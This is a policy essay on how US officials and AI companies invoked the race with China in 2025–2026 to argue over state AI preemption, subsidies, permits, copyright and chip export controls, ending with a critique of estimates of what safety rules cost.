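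In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who supported the moratorium, called the vote a major setback for American leadership in a "global race with countries like China". A week before the vote, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer had predicted, almost correctly, that any serious AI bill from then on would include some version of the moratorium.

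### The defence bill and the executive order

Trump's AI Action Plan, published three weeks after the vote, seemed to suggest that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadband companies, might preempt some state AI laws without Congress. Bullock, in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, thought the commission's power over telecommunications services probably did not extend that far. In September, Cruz proposed letting companies apply for exemptions from federal rules while they tried out AI products. In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he warned that if China won the AI race, the world risked "an order built on surveillance and coercion".

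In October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, to run advertisements supporting federal rather than state AI rules.

The next attempt came in November, through the defence bill. Congress passes one every year, so lawmakers often attach measures that might fail alone. Trump pressed for language that would nullify state AI laws. In a passage quoted by WLF (2026), the blog of a business-friendly legal foundation, he said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state ones. To appeal to conservatives, he also warned of "Woke AI" if Democratic-led states were allowed to regulate, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. This answered Republican doubts better than the argument about China had, because it gave people who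 disliked California's politics a reason to limit the state's power.

It did not persuade the defenders of states' rights. Reason (2025) reported on 4 December that Greene still opposed the provision as federal overreach, as did Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Chip Roy of Texas, two of the House's most independent conservatives. The White House had drafted an executive order on state laws, then held it back after Republican lawmakers complained that it violated the spirit of federalism. The defence bill did not include the preemption Trump wanted, and on 11 December he signed an executive order.

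In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He did not name China in the order, but in defending his policy he said that letting states clutter the rules was too risky in the race with China for AI superiority, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

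In the order, Trump used the race to argue against regulation in general and gave other reasons why state regulation was worse. He objected to the patchwork of state laws, to laws that reached beyond the state's borders, and to laws that he said forced developers to build ideological bias into their models. His example of the last was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. He claimed that the law might make models give false results to avoid unequal outcomes for protected groups.

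The order attacks state laws indirectly:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance for interfering with trade between states.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some broadband money, namely funds left over after paying for the networks themselves.
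- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.
- The FCC was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was to explain when federal law already overrides state laws of the kind Trump had complained about.

The broadband threat closely resembled Cruz's, but it applied even to states that had not accepted new money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, and told them not to propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. The exception for child safety addressed one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium.

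Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied within days that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections to each later step. Butler is right about the president's authority, but the order could still work because a state that fears a long lawsuit or the loss of a grant may weaken its own law.

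### Colorado retreats and other states carry on

Colorado weakened its law after the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people when companies use AI. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's legislature had already amended the law once, and several governors had resisted similar broad AI laws before Trump's order. A month after the signing, the Associated Press wrote that the White House had given no indication of taking a state to court, which seems to conflict with the Justice Department's suit.

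The FTC's commissioners then voted 2 to 0 on 1 July, more than three months after the order's deadline, to seek comments on a draft policy statement. In the draft, the FTC argued that a state law requiring a developer to alter a model's truthful answers forces the developer to mislead its customers, so the law conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices and must give way. The FTC gave the example of a law like the one Colorado had already replaced, which it said federal law "impliedly preempted" to the extent of any conflict.

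The theory's weak step is the claim that preventing discrimination means falsifying answers. A rule that makes an employer test whether its hiring software rejects qualified women does not obviously require the software to give false answers. EPIC also denied that the FTC had any authority to preempt state law. The dispute over the theory concerns deception and discrimination, not the race with China.

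Elsewhere the order does not seem to have deterred legislators. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum. The bills were generally narrower than Colorado's original law and covered subjects such as chatbots for children. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make developers of the largest models write plans to prevent catastrophes, as California and New York already did. They also added a requirement for independent auditors. The bill was on the governor's desk in June. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat and described Illinois as "pretty independent."

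The near-unanimous vote matters because most Republicans voted for the law even though they had heard the president say that laws like it endangered the country's lead over China.

### What Congress would now give in return

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress the recommendations that Trump had asked for, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Mondaq's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the recommendations were not binding. They combined preemption with some federal protections, such as applying existing rules on children's privacy to AI. EPIC complained that they were still "light on protection".

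Obernolte, who had said that Congress could not preempt something with nothing, then worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft national framework for AI. The draft, which they published in June, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and leading members of both parties criticised it severely.

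Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the moratorium or Trump's order. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, decide how their own agencies buy AI, and regulate the businesses and people who use it. The bill would pose much less risk to Tennessee's musicians and Florida's children than Cruz's moratorium. Its targets are close to those in TechNet's 2025 request for a pause on rules for building frontier models.

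In November Trahan proposed a further change, which she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does, but leave stronger ones in place, as the federal minimum wage does. The bill's original wording would stop another state from copying the Illinois requirement for independent auditors, while Trahan's version would allow it if the state's rule was stricter than the federal one. Deciding which law is stricter may be difficult when one requires more audits and another requires faster reports. A floor would also do little to reduce the patchwork of state laws, since each state could still add its own stricter rules.

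By September, Cruz was negotiating a very different bill from a moratorium with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the talks. Their draft would override state laws, but it would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters relied on Senate aides and others close to the talks, who said that the extent of the government's power was still under discussion. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test their models.

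A power to block releases could slow American companies more than anything in SB 1047, which would have left developers to run their own tests and given California no general power to approve a model. In June 2025 Cruz had presented much lighter state rules as a threat to American victory over China. He now said he aimed to address catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. He may have become more worried about AI, or he may have concluded, with good reason after the 99–1 vote, that the Senate would not pass preemption without a serious federal law in return.

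The China argument remained in use. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported in June that Leading the Future still listed competing with China among its purposes. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* described a separate $100 million campaign that combined opposition to state safety laws with a promise to beat China. But the negotiations in Congress had turned to what federal protections the industry would have to accept.

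By the end of November 2026 Congress had passed no law preempting state AI laws, and no court had endorsed the legal theories of the Justice Department's task force or the FTC. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, and the House will then have a Democratic majority.

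## What companies asked for in the name of the race

OpenAI made five groups of proposals in its March 2025 submission. It asked for relief from state laws, easier exports to friendly countries, freedom to train on copyrighted work, help with building data centres, and more government business. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the 15-page document.

That count is weaker evidence than it looks. The White House had asked for ideas on how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD, the federal computing research programme that published the responses. Almost anyone answering that request would have mentioned a rival. It is more useful to ask whether granting each company's request would strengthen the American position against China or mainly benefit the company.

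### Public money for data centres

Lehane wrote that investors around the world had hundreds of billions of dollars ready for AI infrastructure, and that the money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States did not move fast. He supported a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, government loans, and "offtake and guarantees". In an offtake agreement, a buyer commits in advance to purchase a project's output, in this case computing power.

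If investors were eager, it is not obvious why they needed a subsidy to choose the United States, where companies were already spending far more on AI than their Chinese rivals. Lehane's better argument was that newcomers struggle to compete with "hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, because data centres take so much capital to build. A subsidy might therefore help OpenAI catch up with its American rivals, which could be good for competition but has little to do with China.

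OpenAI's requests became more specific that autumn. In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October, Lehane (2025) asked it to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to AI data centres, AI servers, the chip supply chain and electrical equipment such as transformers. Congress had raised the credit in July to 35 percent of a qualifying investment. OpenAI's announced sites represented more than $400 billion of investment over three years. If $200 billion of that had qualified, the credit would have been worth $70 billion.

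The case for including transformer factories is fairly good. By Lehane's account, delivery times for critical equipment often exceeded two years, and a new factory adds to the supply. A credit for data centres would instead have increased demand for the same scarce transformers, and paid companies for projects they had already announced. In the same letter, Lehane wrote that OpenAI was on course to secure its full $500 billion commitment ahead of schedule.

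### The dispute over a federal backstop

Nine days after the letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event about a "backstop" for the company's borrowing. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered "Exactly", according to Tom's Hardware. With a federal backstop, the government repays the lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders charge less interest and will finance a larger share of the project. Lowering the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point saves the borrower $1 billion a year, while taxpayers take on the risk of default.

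Friar also cited competition with China and described AI as "almost a national strategic asset," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

The reaction was hostile, and Friar retracted the remark. Sam Altman wrote the next day that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States (techpartner.news, *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*). David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. On 7 November, officials said they were not considering a backstop (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

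OpenAI's own documents only partly support Altman. The October letter does limit loan guarantees to manufacturers, especially in markets that China distorts, such as copper, aluminium and rare earths. But the March submission endorsed "guarantees" in a passage about the cost of building data centres. Lehane may have meant guaranteed purchases of computing power, since he mentioned guarantees together with offtake. That reading is harder to apply to the next item in his list, which supports tax credits, loans and other means of "credit enhancement", the financial term for making a loan safer for the lender.

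The administration's position was also inconsistent. In an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, Trump had told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative to support large data centres and their suppliers financially, which "could include loans and loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives, and offtake agreements". A project could qualify by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or by committing at least $500 million. In November, officials rejected something close to what the president had listed in July. They could reply that guaranteeing one project in advance is different from rescuing a failed company, although taxpayers can lose money on both.

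Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited the October letter when she wrote to OpenAI. She feared that the company was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees". In Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compared federal support with nineteenth-century railroad subsidies. The government took much of the risk while the railroads kept the rewards, and Congress had to deal with the abuses afterwards. He argued that public support should come with conditions, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms.

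A private company, Nvidia, then offered much of what Friar had described. In July 2026 it was discussing guarantees of about US$250 billion to help OpenAI lease and finance a data centre site in southern Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. By late August Nvidia had cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) gives the final figure as $105 billion. The guarantee starts only once financing, land, power and computing equipment are being arranged, and in return OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment on the site.

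This weakens the claim that beating China required a federal guarantee, since a supplier that stood to gain from the sale was willing to bear the risk. But the project still depends on Washington. The federal government controls the site's power, Japan is paying for it under a trade deal, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helps decide which company gets it.

### Electricity and permits

The companies' case is most convincing on electricity. Data centres need power, and Lehane pointed out in March that a new transmission line can take ten years or more. He proposed a National Transmission Highway Act on the scale of the 1956 law that funded the interstate highways, "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits, and exclusions from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them.

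By October, Lehane was calling the problem the "electron gap". He wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. He asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year.

The comparison with China exaggerates what the United States needs. China has about four times as many people and far more heavy industry to supply. Much of its new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated output. China also can't turn spare electricity into AI without chips, which it lacks. The American power shortage is still real, though, and if the country's advantage is in chips, it wastes that advantage when it lacks the power to run them. The Ohio site alone is planned for 10 gigawatts, about a fifth of all the capacity the United States added in 2024.

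How far the race with China justifies faster permits depends on the permit. A new transmission line serves homes and factories as well as data centres, so there are good reasons to speed it up whatever China does. A "national security waiver" from environmental review, which Lehane suggested for AI zones, is harder to defend. It could cover a data centre that generates advertisements as well as one that serves the Pentagon, and people living nearby would bear the noise, water use and pollution from either. A waiver limited to sites doing government work would fit the national security argument better.

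Lehane also wanted Washington to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to give data centres priority for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. This would speed up AI projects, but it would not produce more turbines, so a utility replacing an old power station would wait longer.

### The government as a customer

OpenAI complained that government purchasing was too slow. Cloud software for federal agencies has to pass a security review called FedRAMP, which Lehane said took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial reviews. Clearance for a company to handle classified work could take a year or longer. He asked for a faster approval route, temporary waivers so that agencies could experiment, and money for custom models trained on classified data.

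In the summary, he justified this by China's ambitious targets for using AI in its public administration, security services and military. The detailed chapter never mentions China and refers only once to "geopolitical competition", in a passage on national security projects. The argument holds for those projects, because an intelligence agency that waits 18 months for a tool its rival already uses is at a disadvantage. Colin Kahl, who has no software to sell, makes the same complaint about slow procurement at the Pentagon. Slow software buying at a pensions office wastes public money but doesn't help China.

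One of the proposed criteria for quick approval is also suspect. A supplier could qualify partly by having its own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That would favour OpenAI and a few competitors over companies that build products on other firms' models. A high score also doesn't show whether a product keeps government data safe, although Lehane's other criteria included security audits.

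By October, Lehane was praising the administration for a much faster version of FedRAMP. He now focused on the Pentagon's security reviews and a shortage of AI chips in the government's classified computing systems. He proposed a "Classified Stargate", named after OpenAI's data centre programme, in which private investors would help build secure data centres for the government. He said this would also free agencies from "hyperscaler constraints", meaning dependence on the cloud companies OpenAI competes with.

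### Copyright

The China argument is weakest on copyright, where OpenAI stated it most dramatically. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use is the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

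This leaves out licensing. A developer that loses a fair use case can still pay for the books and articles it wants, as it pays for chips and electricity. For a company planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, that is mainly a question of cost. The companies' best answer is that a large model learns from millions of works, many with owners nobody can trace, and that American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. At that rate, losing a case about past training could be ruinous. This is a good argument for clear rules and limits on damages, but it does not show that authors should receive nothing.

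The premise about China is plausible but incomplete. Chinese rules introduced in 2023 require developers of generative AI to respect intellectual property in their training data, though developers may well ignore them. Even if they do, the reasoning is too broad, because it would excuse American companies from any law that Chinese competitors break. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane himself accused the Communist Party of regarding violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw".

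A better argument for fair use relies on what training does. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), the copyright scholar Sag calls training "nonexpressive" because the developer copies works to extract patterns, not for anyone to read. Sag too wanted the government to affirm fair use to maintain American leadership, but the strength of his legal argument doesn't depend on China having an AI industry.

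OpenAI's requests to the government were milder than its warning. Lehane asked officials to oppose restrictive copyright rules abroad, follow the lawsuits and "weigh in" where important principles were at stake. He also asked them to digitise government records and make them available for training, which would add data without taking anything from authors.

### What the other companies asked for

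Google made the same request in less alarming terms. Its submission backed copyright exceptions for training on "publicly available material", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Google argued that such exceptions let AI systems learn from prior knowledge and had unlocked "scientific and social advances", as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption to train their AI*. McKay's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* does, however, place the company's proposals on energy, regulation and international standards in the context of growing competition from China and other countries.

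Anthropic took the China threat at least as seriously as OpenAI did, but used it to ask for different things. It wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, stricter export controls, and government testing of powerful models for national security risks. The testing would have created work for Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz used its warning about China to argue against state laws, while Meta complained about the cost of those laws.

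OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers of countries in an export rule from Biden's last days in office, but moving more countries into the top tier and removing limits on how much computing power they could buy. It wanted China to stay in the bottom tier and American diplomats to coordinate a global ban on Huawei's chips. No major technology company that March suggested giving China leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), although chip sales to China were soon in dispute again.

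### What the government adopted

The White House responded in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*, which has the words "Winning the Race" on its cover and likens the contest to the space race. The plan states that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, a comparison OpenAI also made that October.

| Request | China argument | Outcome by late 2026 |
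|---|---|---|
| Loans, guarantees and purchase commitments for data centres | Investors' money would otherwise go to Chinese-backed projects | Trump ordered a support initiative in July 2025. Officials ruled out a backstop that November, and Nvidia provided a private guarantee in 2026. |
| Tax credit for data centres | The United States must build fast enough to keep its lead | The White House did not include it in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress. |
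| Faster permits | Slow approvals hold back American AI in a global competition | Trump ordered new exclusions from environmental review and opened federal land. |
| 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year | China added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51 | The March 2026 recommendations favoured on-site power plants but set no national target. |
| Easier sales to government | China has ambitious targets for official use of AI | The Action Plan proposed a common purchasing system, and security approvals became faster. |
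| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | The White House agreed with the companies about the law but left the decision to the courts. |
| Access to government data | More data would strengthen the American lead | The White House asked Congress to fund it. |

The companies did best on permits. The plan recommends putting data centres through a faster federal approval process and exploring a nationwide water permit that would not require notice before construction. The executive order on permits came out the same month as the plan. Bloomberg Government's *White House Rolls Out New Action Plan to Speed AI Development* (2025) reported that in September, on the day officials met leaders of the AI and data centre industries, the White House announced further steps to streamline environmental reviews.

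The companies got less than they wanted on copyright. The Action Plan has no section on it. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House said it believed that training on copyrighted material was legal, acknowledged that others disagreed, and asked Congress not to interfere while the courts decided. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies for payment. In the same document, it asked Congress to make sure that data centres did not raise household electricity bills, and to leave states free to decide where data centres may go.

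The administration often already wanted what the companies asked for, so none of this proves that the companies persuaded anyone. Lehane presented the loans, guarantees and sovereign wealth fund as ideas the administration had proposed. Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, two months before OpenAI wrote. Biden had issued his own order on AI infrastructure a few days before Trump took office, and Trump's July order replaced it.

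It would be a better sign of influence if the government had adopted an unusual request from one company. OpenAI's more distinctive ideas did poorly by that test. The plan's chapters on permits and the grid don't include a National Transmission Highway Act, AI Economic Zones or the use of the Defense Production Act to reserve turbines. Biden's three tiers of countries did not last either. The ideas that survived were mostly ones that much of the industry and the administration already agreed on. The companies may still have affected the details or the order of priorities, but public documents would not show this.

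Under the plan, agencies were also to buy advanced language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias", a condition OpenAI had not requested. When a company calls its product a strategic asset, it gives the government a reason to say how that product should behave.

### Scale AI, Palantir and the Pentagon

Companies that sell AI to the military had been using the China argument for longer. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI addressed a newspaper advertisement to Trump, with a code linking to a letter. In the letter, Wang set out a five-point plan and warned that China's abilities were surging and that the United States might fall behind.

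Wang had made a similar case to a House Armed Services subcommittee. He said China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country that brought new technology into warfare fastest would win, Transformer reports. Alex Karp, who runs the data analysis company Palantir, put the choice more starkly: "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI." Scale and Palantir both pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Scale received a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, though the government may spend much less than that.

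Wang's spending comparison depends heavily on what he was counting. Total investment is now far higher in the United States, but most of that money pays for commercial data centres and does little to get software to soldiers. His point about adoption is sounder, because an army gains nothing from a model it has not learned to use. Karp's claim is much weaker, because several countries already own AI.

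Demand also came from the Pentagon. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, urged technology companies to work with the military on AI and cited China's ambitions. Even when the military need is real, the Pentagon must still decide whether Scale or Palantir is the best company to meet it, and at what price. Competitive bidding and field tests can answer that, whereas a warning about China applies equally to every bidder.

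In return, the Action Plan recommends that the Pentagon negotiate agreements with cloud providers and data centre operators for priority access to their computing power in a national emergency. If data centres are as important to national defence as the companies say, those companies have little ground for refusing.

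## Chip sales and safety rules: is the argument applied consistently?

If the United States must keep its lead over China, it has reason to be careful about selling China the chips it lacks, as well as about imposing safety rules at home. Yet some of the people who have used this argument most forcefully against safety rules, including David Sacks, have supported the chip sales. Their answer to the charge of inconsistency depends on what they think the two countries are competing for.

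### Why both sides of the chip dispute cite China

At an Axios summit in Washington in September 2025, officials and executives agreed that the United States had to win the AI race but disagreed about how. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reports that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan measured success by market share. By that measure, selling American chips everywhere, including in China, would help the United States win. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that chips might be the only advantage the United States still had, and that selling them to China was "mortgaging our future as a country".

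Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony on 3 December 2026 that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The argument is that once engineers have written programs for Nvidia's chips, switching to Huawei's takes time and money, so a Chinese industry that runs on Nvidia has some reason to stay. If Washington cuts off sales, Chinese developers have to write for Huawei's chips instead. Huawei then gains a home market without American competitors and can spend the revenue on developing better chips to sell abroad. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports Huang's warning about such a protected market.

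Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues the opposite in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He doubts that sales would make China dependent on American chips, because Beijing has wanted industrial self-sufficiency for decades and can keep its own chip programme going even when American chips are cheaper. China would therefore use Nvidia's chips now while developing its own. Every chip that goes to China is also one that an American company cannot use. Alexander compares the sales to selling the Soviet Union rockets during the space race.

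Beijing's later actions support him on dependence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were angry and told developers not to buy the chips on offer, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of any Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World. American companies cannot make Chinese developers dependent on chips that their government forbids them to buy. But if China refuses the chips, it also gains less computing power from American sales than the hawks had feared.

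Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's success counts against the controls either way. If the company managed without American chips, China does not need them, and if it obtained them illegally, the controls do not work. But DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, American chips that the first version of the rules allowed, so its success is little evidence of what a tighter ban would do.

Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, took a middle position at the Axios summit. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but otherwise wanted American technology to spread as widely as possible. Much of the practical dispute since then has been about which chips the controls should cover.

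### From the H20 to the 2026 defence bill

In the summer of 2025 Trump's officials reversed their ban on selling Nvidia's H20 to China, after Huang lobbied the president in person. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Lutnick. The administration planned to take 15 percent of the revenue from such sales, a fee that is hard to justify under either theory of the race. If the chips endanger the American lead, a payment to the Treasury does not make them less dangerous, and if the sales strengthen America's position, it makes little sense to tax them.

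That autumn Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the annual defence bill. A year later, Huang told senators that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first", which is close to what the act would have guaranteed. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored the act, said at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Nvidia could support the principle and still object to the paperwork of a law enforcing it, but opposing a rule that puts American customers first is awkward for a company that argues for American leadership.

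In December 2025, Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. The decision mattered less than either side expected because Beijing limited imports. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

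A Chinese developer can also use American chips without importing any, by renting time on them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict this with a rule that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Congress was investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, had diverted chips to China, and Huang had not disclosed a relationship with one of its former executives. Huang briefly lost his post. He testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. But he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with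 Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

Lawmakers had meanwhile returned to the defence bill, and in July 2026 they moved to add three chip measures to it. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften them (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the measures. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

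The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. As of early December, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

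Scott opened the hearing with Huang by saying that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner. He added that "the race is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), rejecting the measure Sriram Krishnan had proposed a year earlier. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, promised to fight for strong limits on AI development, but said that people who disagreed about AI regulation could still agree to keep American AI technology from the Chinese military. So two senators who may well want different domestic AI rules could support the same chip controls.

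### Alexander's estimate of what safety rules cost

Opponents of safety rules seldom say how much of the American lead a given rule would use up. In November 2025, Alexander tried to estimate this for SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal law proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball, all of which centre on disclosure and tests for catastrophic dangers.

Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests. Alexander guessed that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo about $15 million, and he allowed $25 million for a company doing the same work at higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another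 1 percent for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which safety advocates were likely to ask for next.

He put America's total computing power at ten times China's. If training costs rise by 2 percent, the same budget buys a training run about 2 percent smaller, so the lead shrinks from 10-fold to about 9.8-fold.

Alexander compares this with the effect of chip exports, using projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. His figure of a 10-fold lead covers all the computing power each country has, while the export projections cover only what each would add during 2026.

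| Scenario | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| No new safety rules | Total computing power | 10-fold |
| Rules add 2 percent to training costs | Size of run the lead can buy | 9.8-fold |
| Rules add 10 percent | Size of run the lead can buy | 9.1-fold |
| Ten rules add 10 percent each, compounded | Size of run the lead can buy | 3.9-fold |
| Export controls without smuggling | Computing power added in 2026 | 31-fold |
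| Export controls with smuggling at its usual rate | Computing power added in 2026 | 10-fold |
| Direct sales of Blackwell-class chips to China | Computing power added in 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Alexander concludes that exports could cut a 30-fold lead to 1.7-fold. That overstates the effect of a decision to sell, because smuggling had already brought the 31-fold figure down to about 10. A single year of additions at a 1.7-fold ratio also would not reduce the total lead to 1.7-fold. If America starts the year with 10 units of computing power and China with 1, and America adds 10 while China adds 5.9 (a ratio of 1.7), the totals are 20 and 6.9, a 2.9-fold lead.

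With this correction, his comparison still holds by a wide margin. Alexander equates a 10-fold lead with one to two years. If computing power grows at a steady percentage rate, as is usually assumed, a 2 percent cost uses up three to six days of the lead. A year of direct sales would use up six to thirteen months.

### Bringing the figures up to 2026

Colin Kahl's more recent figures put the American share of the world's AI computing power at 70 percent and the Chinese share at 10 percent, a 7-fold lead. This is smaller than Alexander's figure, which may be due to a different way of counting. The best Chinese models were about half a year behind in 2026, rather than one or two years. On these numbers, a 2 percent cost would reduce the computing lead from 7-fold to 6.9-fold and shorten the roughly 180-day lead in models by about two days.

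The 1.7-fold scenario did not happen, because Washington allowed sales of the older H200 but not Blackwell. But access to chips still seems to matter a great deal to Chinese developers. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all remote access to Nvidia chips. A company has reason to exaggerate how much a rule harms it, but a delay of that size would be a far larger effect than any estimate for SB 53.

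The estimate for safety rules depends on the training run being very expensive. If the run cost $1 billion, the same $25 million of testing would be 2.5 percent of the cost. Alexander's tenfold allowance for delay and complexity would raise that to 25 percent, and the lead would fall from 10-fold to 8-fold. This is a good reason to apply such rules only to the largest developers, as SB 53 does.

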